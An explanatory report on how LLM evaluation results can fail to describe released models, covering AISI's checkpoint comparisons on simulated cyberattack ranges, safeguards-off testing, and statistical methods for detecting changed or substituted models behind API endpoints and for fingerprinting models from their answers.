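Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, require a developer who wants a model listed before its release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one that will be released. If Arena determines that the two differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a difference. It also lets developers choose a system prompt for their models, so the same weights could still behave differently on the leaderboard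 and through the API.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The o3 and Maverick scores made the released models look better than they were. Testing an early checkpoint can also make a model look weaker than it later becomes, which is more worrying if the test measures a dangerous capability.

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of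 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Going from 3 to 6 looks like a doubling, but ten attempts each are too few to show a difference. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the checkpoints are equally good. Together they had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If those successes had fallen at random between two groups of ten, the chance that the older checkpoint would get three or fewer is

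Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would produce a gap of three or more in over a third of such comparisons.

This does not show that the checkpoints were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from about 12 percentage points worse to 60 better, so the data are consistent with both no improvement and a very large one. Because the older checkpoint succeeded three times, the newer one would have needed nine successes to bring *p* below 0.05. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt,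 that could take more than four billion tokens per checkpoint.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence. If AISI also gave the older checkpoint ten attempts at it, the comparison is 0 successes against 3 (*p* ≈ 0.21). An exact test on both simulations together gives *p* ≈ 0.07. AISI's judgement that the newer checkpoint was stronger is therefore plausible, and AISI may have further evidence in the number of steps each attempt completed.

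The comparison hardly matters for a safety claim that a model cannot do a task. The newer checkpoint's three successes in May show that it could complete Cooling Tower, so anyone who had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could not would have been wrong about that checkpoint. Even before the May result, the April result was weak support for such a claim, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one of every twenty such tests.

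The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the older Mythos Preview checkpoint and half as many as the newer one. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates". A reader who has only the name "Mythos Preview" cannot tell which result applies.

### Tests with the safeguards off

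Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a configuration that the public will not get. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A classifier that blocks hacking requests can hide how good the model is at hacking. If an attacker later gets around the classifier, the result without it will better reflect the danger.

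*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. A developer can remove safeguards by turning off a classifier, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, which changes them. Fine-tuning can also make the model worse at the task. In two chemical and biological tests it cites, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so the safeguards-off score is not always the highest that an attacker could reach.

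Someone who repeated AISI's tests on the public version of GPT-6 Astra would change both the checkpoint and the safeguards. If the model refused most of the tasks, the low score would be evidence about the safeguards, but it would not refute AISI's findings about capability. Checking those findings would require OpenAI to provide access to the released weights with the classifiers off.

### Why evaluators get early checkpoints

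Developers who want test results to inform a release decision need them before the launch, so evaluators often test a model while it is still being trained. If the evaluators waited for the final weights, the developer would have to postpone the launch or go ahead without the results. McCaslin and colleagues write that evaluators work under intense time pressure because developers prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules.

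Early testing also gives the developer time to fix problems the evaluators find. But a fix that involves more training produces another checkpoint, so the more of these fixes a test leads to, the less exactly its results describe the released model.

One solution is to freeze the model for several weeks before launch and test only the frozen version. This makes the result much easier to interpret but delays the launch. A developer that won't accept the delay has to argue that the early result still applies to the released model.

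### Carrying an early result over

Suppose a developer wants to show that its released model is below a danger threshold *T* on some test. An early checkpoint scored *s*, with a margin of error *e*. If later training and other changes can have added at most *δ*, the developer can carry the result over when

*s* + *e* + *δ* < *T*.

For example, suppose the threshold is 60% and the early score is 40% on a test with 100 questions. The one-sided 95% margin of error is about 8 points. If *δ* is 10 points, the score, margin and *δ* add up to 58%, just below the threshold. With an early score of 45%, the total would be 63%, and the developer would have to test the final model.

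Justifying *δ* is the difficult part. McCaslin and colleagues want developers who tested only another version to estimate how its capability differs from the released model's. They suggest comparing the two on a benchmark that is not yet saturated, or describing the important differences in training and their likely effects. They also accept a brief qualitative description. This helps a reader, but a description such as "slightly more training" cannot show that the total stays below *T*, because it gives no number for *δ*.

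Comparing the tested and released versions on another benchmark may miss the difference that matters. Both may score the same on general science questions while one is much better at attacking networks, so the benchmark should test the same skills as the dangerous task. The developer could also check how much earlier models' scores changed between a similar checkpoint and release. This record would be more convincing if it covered many models and the developer published all of it.

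Spot re-tests are more direct. The developer or an outside evaluator repeats part of the original test on the final version, with the same harness, token limit and safeguards. A very small re-test can only catch a large change. If both versions score 40% on 20 questions, the result still leaves room for a true improvement of about 25 points. Excluding an improvement of more than 10 points takes about 130 questions, even when the two scores come out equal. (These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent.)

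For rare and serious capabilities, it makes sense to concentrate on tasks that the early checkpoint failed, such as Cooling Tower, because an improvement would show up there. Thirty failures in thirty attempts would exclude a success rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, while ten failures in ten attempts would exclude only rates above 26%. The evaluator should choose the tasks and the number of attempts before seeing any results from the final version. Otherwise the developer could stop after a run of failures.

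### When the argument fails

It is not reasonable to carry a result over if the developer has since trained the model on the skill tested. A developer that tested for hacking ability and then trained the model on programming and security tasks for a month has no good reason to expect a small *δ*. The same is true if the released model gets new tools or more compute per answer. Tests of the text-only o3 preview could not have established any limit on what the released o3 could do with images.

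A saturated test cannot provide *δ* either. The Mythos Preview version in AISI's May report completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, so those tasks could not have shown any further improvement. A test can also miss an improvement when both versions score zero, because the newer one may be close to succeeding.

Claims about behaviour, such as refusal rates, carry over from the tested model to the released one less well than claims about capability, as the updates to GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed. Refusal tests are usually cheap to run, so there is little reason not to repeat them on the final weights with the release system prompt and filters.

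A developer may also have a motive for submitting a version that differs from the release. Meta's experimental Maverick suited Chatbot Arena's voters, so its rating was a poor guide to the released model. In a safety test, a developer could instead submit an unusually weak or cautious checkpoint. An outside evaluator can guard against this by also asking for the final version and choosing which tests to repeat on it.

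Outsiders can examine the developer's estimate of *δ* only while both versions still exist. If a release decision relied on an early checkpoint, the developer should keep that checkpoint and the final weights, so that both can be run on the same tasks if someone later questions the estimate.

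## How can an outsider test whether two endpoints serve the same model?

A developer that has kept both sets of weights can compare the files, but an outsider usually has only an endpoint to call and perhaps some saved answers from an earlier date. That is enough for an equality test, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The outputs can be from two endpoints or from one endpoint on two dates.

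### Why identical requests get different answers

Because sampling is random, two calls to an unchanged model seldom return the same text. If two responses had a 95% chance of agreeing at each token, they would agree on all of the first 50 tokens only about 8% of the time. A checker therefore learns almost nothing from comparing a single answer from each endpoint.

The same model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

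The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Still, repeating the same large matrix multiplication on one graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* therefore argues that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation for the variation, are mostly not the cause.

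According to the lab, the answer depends on other customers' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the software groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed can't prevent this. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, other requests in the batch can also influence which sub-networks a token passes through.

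*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) treats differences in hardware and serving software as a separate source of variation, so anyone comparing two hosting companies has to expect this variation too.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four open-weight models on four types of GPU, 50 times per setting, and mixed each test prompt with randomly chosen other prompts. The range over the 50 runs was below 0.01% for about 90% of the token probabilities they tracked, but it reached 5% for roughly 1% of them.

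The large movements occurred where several tokens had a real chance of coming next. With two candidates, the first has probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the gap between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If rounding shifts *d* by a small amount *ε*, then *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.1. The logarithm of *p* changes by about (1 − *p*)*ε*, so the log probability of an unlikely token still carries nearly all the noise. A checker who compares log probabilities will therefore see them fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model.

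Providers could remove the batch effect by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version and 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that this would slow responses for every customer, including those who don't need repeatable answers. Providers could also use higher numerical precision, which reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it in work by Yuan and colleagues cited in *CoRun* (2026).

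If a provider fixed the order of additions, a checker with the same weights, software and type of GPU could rerun a request and require an exact match. Hosts rarely share all three, so *DiFR* predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary.

### Comparing sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from the endpoint with many from a reference system, using the same set of prompts. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy that the checker runs. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, it can be the same endpoint at an earlier date.

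The test needs a measure of distance between two piles of text. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two answers are. For a given prompt,

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the reference, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E means the average. The formula compares the similarity within each pile with the similarity between the piles. If *P* = *Q*, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero.

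Their most effective kernel, related to the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "It is blue" and "It is clear", and the endpoint answers with "It looks grey" and "It looks dull". If each word is one token, the two reference answers match in two places, and so do the two endpoint answers. Each reference answer matches each endpoint answer in only one place. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

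A permutation test checks whether a distance of 2 could be due to chance. If both sides had the same distribution, it would not matter which answer came from which side, so the checker can pool the four answers and regroup them. There are three ways to split them into two pairs. The actual split gives a distance of 2, and the other two each give −1. The *p*-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed distance, which here is one in three. Four answers can therefore never provide strong evidence. With hundreds of answers, a computer tries many random regroupings, and the checker rejects the null hypothesis if, say, fewer than 5% of them reach the observed distance.

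The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Comparing two benchmark scores amounts to using a very coarse kernel, based only on whether each answer is right. This comparison would have missed most of the change in GPT-3.5's answers to the medical exam in 2023. At the other extreme, a kernel that counts only exact matches between whole answers can in theory detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no exact matches.

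Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantization to four and eight bits, 16-bit weights, and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). They asked the models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, at temperature 1 and with up to 50 tokens per answer. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%.

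The test had much less power to detect 16-bit weights substituted for the 32-bit original. That matters little in itself, since 16 bits is a normal format for serving models, but other changes that affect the text equally little would be just as hard to detect. Replacing the model was much easier to detect. The test always distinguished models from different families, and distinguished two pairs of closely related Llama models about three times in four.

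The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It worked even when the researchers had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. Ordinary prompts can therefore reveal a change that the developer made for an unrelated purpose.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both references. They used a 1% significance level and repeated each test on ten samples. They counted an endpoint as different if at least half of the repeats rejected the null hypothesis.

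Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Together AI passed on all four of its endpoints, although it disclosed that it used quantization. Either the tested endpoints were not quantized or the test did not detect the quantization. Liang co-founded Together AI and declares this as a conflict of interest. The company did not see the results before publication.

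The endpoints that failed may still have used the right weights. Outputs from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's answers were also unusually similar to one another. When asked to continue a passage about a book, its version named the same publisher and year all three times, while the reference's answers varied. This could happen if the host used the right weights but ignored the requested temperature.

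Each of the three sets of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93 to run at the most expensive endpoint, and all three together cost less than two cents at the cheapest. A checker could easily afford one such comparison in March and another in July, but hourly monitoring of many endpoints would cost much more.

### One letter and its log probabilities

A sampled token is a single draw, whereas log probabilities show how likely the model considered several candidates. Chauvin and colleagues use them in log-probability tracking, the method behind their survey of 189 endpoints. It works as follows:

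1. Send the letter "x" several times to each of the two systems, and ask for one token of output with log probabilities.
2. If a token appears in some replies but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply. Endpoints list only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so the missing value can't be higher than this.
3. Average the log probabilities of each token separately for each system.
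4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

With *n* tokens and averages *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ*, the result is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with average log probabilities of −0.20 and −1.80 in March and −0.35 and −1.50 in July. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so their mean, *S*, is 0.225. The first token's probability fell from about 82% to 70%, and the second's rose from about 17% to 22%. To check whether this change is larger than normal fluctuation, the researchers again use a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and count how often *S* is at least as large as the observed value.

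To find out how small a change the method can detect, they built TinyChange, a benchmark of deliberately altered models. It contains 58 variants of each of five open-weight models. Some went through between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning, others lost a fraction of their weights, and others had random noise added to theirs. The researchers compared three methods, using ten samples per prompt on each side:

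| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a knowledge test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt every hour, so each ten-sample test uses several hours of data.

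The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap a good deal, so the algebra questions may be nearly as accurate overall. But they cost over two thousand times as much and were less sensitive to small changes. When the researchers removed weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 missing. Reaching the same AUC required removing one weight in 16 for the algebra questions and half the weights for Model Equality Testing.

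All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and limits how the weights can change. In one test model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a regular step. The largest model in TinyChange had only eight billion parameters, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how sensitive the methods would be on a flagship model.

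Many endpoints also don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and only 23% returned them.

### Why hourly monitoring needs a strict threshold

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons of an unchanged system with itself. That is tolerable for a single comparison between March and July. But a monitor that tests every hour makes 24 × 365 = 8,760 comparisons a year and should expect

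0.05 × 8,760 = 438

false alarms per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint and year, so a real change would be lost among hundreds of mistakes. (When consecutive tests share most of their data, the false alarms come in clusters, but the expected number is the same.)

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For hourly monitoring, that gives 0.05 / 8,760, or about 0.0000057, and keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction for a related problem, that of comparing many features of generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, where each extra feature adds another chance of a false alarm.

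Small samples can't meet such a level. Twenty replies can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and swapping the two groups gives the same *S*. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/184,756, or about 0.000011, which is still too large to trigger an alarm. With 24 replies on each side there are trillions of splits, but the computer would have to try several hundred thousand of them every hour to estimate such a small *p*-value.

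In their field tests, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the *p*-value with their cautious threshold. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The change from 82% to 70% in the example above, with *S* = 0.225, would not have counted.

Of the 37 suspected changes that still passed this threshold, 34 were on open-weight models. A majority was expected, since most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host open-weight models. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine changes across 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. Chutes had more changes in total (11), but across 71 endpoints.

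Nobody has confirmed these changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the companies about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The rule is strict enough that most of the 37 changes are probably real, but without confirmation the researchers could not measure how often it is wrong.

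A provider could also defeat the method by recognising the one-letter requests and sending back stored values. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when called through OpenRouter, which made the test more expensive there. The direct API still accepted one-token requests.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get close to the same sensitivity without log probabilities. Their method, B3IT, relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable answer. At temperature *τ*, the first of two tied tokens has probability

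1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*τ*)),

where *d* is again the gap between their logits. With an exact tie, *d* = 0 and each token comes up half the time at any temperature. Now suppose a small change to the weights raises *d* to 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability rises only to 50.25%, which nobody could notice without a huge sample. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. The endpoint used to alternate between two answers and now always gives the same one.

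Rounding and batch effects make exact ties common enough to use in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the checker sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Every later check needs only three new answers per input.

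Three answers to one border input would be too few, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even though the model is unchanged. The probability of this happening with all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that price, the best other text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. It cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

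Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public record of Together AI redirecting requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January 2026. This match is better evidence than the earlier survey had, because the method detected a change that certainly happened. The other seven changes have not been directly confirmed in this way.

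B3IT needs a temperature at or near zero, which neither GPT-6 Astra nor the newer Claude models support. A checker testing GPT-6 Astra can't use log probabilities or border inputs, so has to compare larger sets of ordinary answers instead.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

The tests described so far have used the null hypothesis that two systems have exactly the same distribution or, in the Llama survey, that a system matches one of two distributions. This is too strict for some purposes. Two honest hosts may use different default temperatures, penalise repetition differently or add their own system prompts, and a test for exact equality would count all of these as changes.

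Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle this problem for open-weight models. They work at TokenRhythm, a technology company, and they are looking for hosts that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The checker sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each. The checker then runs the claimed model on each answer and asks how surprising every token was. If *sₜ* is the surprise at token *t* (minus the log probability of that token), *Hₜ* the average surprise the model would expect there, and *σₜ*² its variance, the score of the answer is

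*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²).

An answer that the claimed model generated at the assumed temperature should have a *z* near zero, while an answer from another model often contains tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability.

The next step removes differences in settings. A host that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers more surprising, so the method looks for the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to about zero. If a cheaper model wrote only some of the answers, a few high scores remain after this adjustment, so the checker counts the scores above 3. If the scores followed a perfect normal curve, about 0.3 of the 200 would be above 3, but honest configurations can produce more. Mei and colleagues simulated between 16 and 19 honest configurations and set the limit on this count high enough that each would exceed it at most about 5% of the time. The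 limits ranged from five to eight answers.

The method falsely flagged each of 26 endpoints presumed honest in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Keeping false alarms this low required a complete list of the settings an honest endpoint might use. When the list left out the settings that penalise repetition, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time.

To measure how often the method detects a substitution, the researchers replaced 10% of a model's answers with answers from another model. The method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When its answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the method detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.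 All the substitutions were artificial, so the method has not yet caught a host known to swap models.

Mei and colleagues also report that Model Equality Testing had no power in their setting, even with ten answers per prompt. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison, because the test competes with Mei and colleagues' own method and they ran an adapted version, with a limit wide enough to allow for all the honest configurations. The result is plausible, though, because a test that has to accept many different distributions as honest will fail to detect a substitution that changes one answer in ten.

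Testers who allow for honest differences between endpoints have to decide in advance which ones are harmless. API-TAIL usually passed endpoints with four-bit weights when the answers were short, which would be a mistake if quantization affected the result in question. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged one host that openly adds its own system prompt. That flag would be useful for a claim about refusals but might be unnecessary for one about knowledge. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT or Claude.

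### What a rejection means

If a test rejects and the checker has allowed for the number of tests, the two sets of outputs probably came from different distributions. New weights, a new system prompt and a new type of GPU could all be the reason, and an equality test can't tell them apart. (Naming a substitute takes another kind of method, which compares the answers with those of known models.)

A detected difference may also be unimportant. Chauvin and colleagues found that one of the 37 suspected changes, at the host Chutes, altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities. They think Chutes probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between the endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps.

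Larger samples make this problem worse, because they reveal smaller differences. With enough answers, a test could probably distinguish two data centres that run the same weights on different GPUs. The checker should therefore report the estimated distance along with the *p*-value, and compare that distance with a familiar one, such as the distance between two successive snapshots.

### What a non-rejection means

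A test that finds no difference is only as informative as its power. Suppose a checker thinks it equally likely that the model has changed or stayed the same, and runs a test at the 5% level with a power of 77.4%. If the test doesn't reject, the probability of a change falls from 50% to

0.226 / (0.226 + 0.95) ≈ 19%.

If the test's power were 15%, which might be realistic for a very subtle change, finding no difference would lower the probability that the endpoints serve different models only to 47%, so the test would hardly be worth running. A checker can estimate the power beforehand by testing two snapshots that are known to differ slightly.

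The result also applies only to the dates and prompts tested, so the best prompts to use are those from the disputed evaluation. If the developer saved ten answers to each question when it got 62% in March, the checker who got 54% can collect ten more per question in July with the same settings and compare the two sets. A statistically significant difference would be evidence that the system has changed. If a comparison with good power found no difference, the checker should first check whether the two parties ran the original evaluation differently.

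## Can a model be recognised from its answers?

An equality test can show that two endpoints differ, but not which model is behind either one. Identifying the model requires a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of answers that lets a checker recognise a known model.

A fingerprint can identify a model despite small differences in its answers that an equality test would detect, such as those that can arise when two hosts run the same weights in different number formats. This tolerance is useful for checking whether a host is selling a cheap model under an expensive name, but it is a drawback when checking whether two versions of the same model are identical.

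### Comparing likelihoods

The checker first enrols reference models by asking each one the same short questions several times and counting how often each answer comes up. The checker then asks the suspect endpoint those questions and works out which reference model would be most likely to give the same answers.

Suppose there are two reference models and two questions, "Name a bird" and "Name a smell", each requiring a one-word answer. The endpoint answers "heron" and "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground).

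| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "heron" | 60% | 10% |
| Answers "petrichor" | 50% | 20% |
| Gives both answers | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

Each question goes in a separate request, so a model's first answer doesn't influence its second, and the checker can multiply the probabilities. Model A is 15 times as likely as model B to give this pair of answers. If the endpoint serves one of these two models, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it serves A is now 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%.

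### Forty one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used this method on 94 models, with 96 questions such as "Name a poet" and eight answers to each. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so Parikh added their logarithms. The score of a model is

Σ log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)],

where *n* is how often the model gave that answer during enrolment, *N* is its number of enrolled answers to the question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. If *V* is 20, a model that never answered "heron" in eight attempts still gets a probability of about 1% for it.

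To measure accuracy, Parikh held back some answers from each model and tried to identify the model from them:

| Questions, one answer each | Exact model | Right family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Guessing would have been right 1.1% of the time. With five questions, most mistakes confused a model with one from another family. With forty, nearly half confused it with a relative, and with 96 all of them did. Related models are therefore the hardest to tell apart, and they are the ones that someone checking for version drift most needs to distinguish. Parikh's list includes successive releases such as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but no two dated snapshots of the same version, so the 92.5% does not show how well the method would distinguish `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

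The fingerprints still worked fairly well when the date, system prompt or hosting service changed. Parikh repeated 31 of the questions with 14 models on a later day, asking each question twice, and identified the model 98% of the time. This fell to 89% when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and to 86% when the system prompt gave the model a name and a friendly character. In a blind trial with all the questions, Parikh also recognised all ten models tested on a second hosting service.

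A fingerprint's accuracy depends on its reference answers, though. Parikh collected those for DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter between 3 July and 30 September 2026. DeepSeek changed the model behind its own `deepseek-v4-flash` name twice in that period. If OpenRouter forwarded some requests to DeepSeek's service, the fingerprint may mix answers from different models.

### Models that nobody enrolled

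Parikh's method always picks one of the enrolled models, so it assigns a model that isn't enrolled to the one with the most similar answers. For example, Palmyra X5, a model sold by the company Writer, and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. If Parikh had not enrolled Palmyra, the method would probably have identified an endpoint serving it as Qwen3. Parikh did not test any way of rejecting all the candidates.

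One way around this is to check only whether an endpoint is close enough to the model it claims to serve. Bruckner (2026) did this for 165 models in *One Token Is Enough*, using questions that need only one token of output. With the full set of questions and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, the check accepted 7.3% of impostors and rejected 7.3% of genuine models. With about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%. The check can reject an impostor that was never enrolled, but it doesn't identify it.

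*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) allows the verdict "cannot attribute". Xi compared different models' input token counts for the same texts, which depend on their tokenizers. The count for an anonymous model, Ox Alpha, was always 75 higher than for GLM-5.3, on both short and long texts, which suggested a shared tokenizer and a fixed hidden prompt. The developer later confirmed that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. But the difference from GLM-5.2 was just as constant, so token counts alone could identify the family but not the version.

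### Why LLMmap is poor at separating snapshots

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) developed an earlier method from computer security, *LLMmap*, to identify the model inside an application, such as a company's chatbot, without knowing its system prompt or settings. They looked for questions whose answers vary a lot between models but stay similar when the same model runs with a different prompt, temperature or set of retrieved documents. Their candidates included questions about who created the model, requests that it should refuse, and sentences that switch languages.

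Pasquini and colleagues chose eight questions and trained a neural network on the answers. One version of the network converts each set of answers into a list of numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for the same model under different configurations, and dissimilar lists for different models. When the researchers added a model to the reference database without retraining the network on it, this version recognised that model 81.2% of the time on average. Another version chooses directly from 42 known models and was right 95.3% of the time.

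LLMmap's network is trained to ignore configuration, which makes it useful for identifying models inside applications but less suitable for comparing snapshots. A light retraining may change a model's answers less than a new system prompt does, so a network trained to ignore the effect of the prompt can easily miss the effect of the retraining too.

LLMmap can distinguish some closely related models. It recognised each of three successive releases of Mistral 7B Instruct more than 92% of the time, after training on labelled answers from all three. Its lowest accuracy, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with fine-tuned versions of the same model.

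Later tests found harder cases. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tried to detect substitutes for eight models. On the hardest substitutes for two open-weight models, LLMmap had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.47, about the level of guessing, although it perfectly separated the substitutes for several other models. LLMmap can also fail to identify a model's parent. In a test reported in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

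### Four exceptions among 96 endpoints

On 2 October 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions to check hosts on OpenRouter. The audit cost $7.20 and produced results for 96 endpoints advertised as serving 13 open-weight models. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model.

The clearest exception was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked only 91st of the 94 models by similarity. Parikh then asked the endpoint for its name three times, and two of the answers were Gemma 4. The endpoint also billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly as Gemma's own hosts did, while Maverick's hosts billed them as 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

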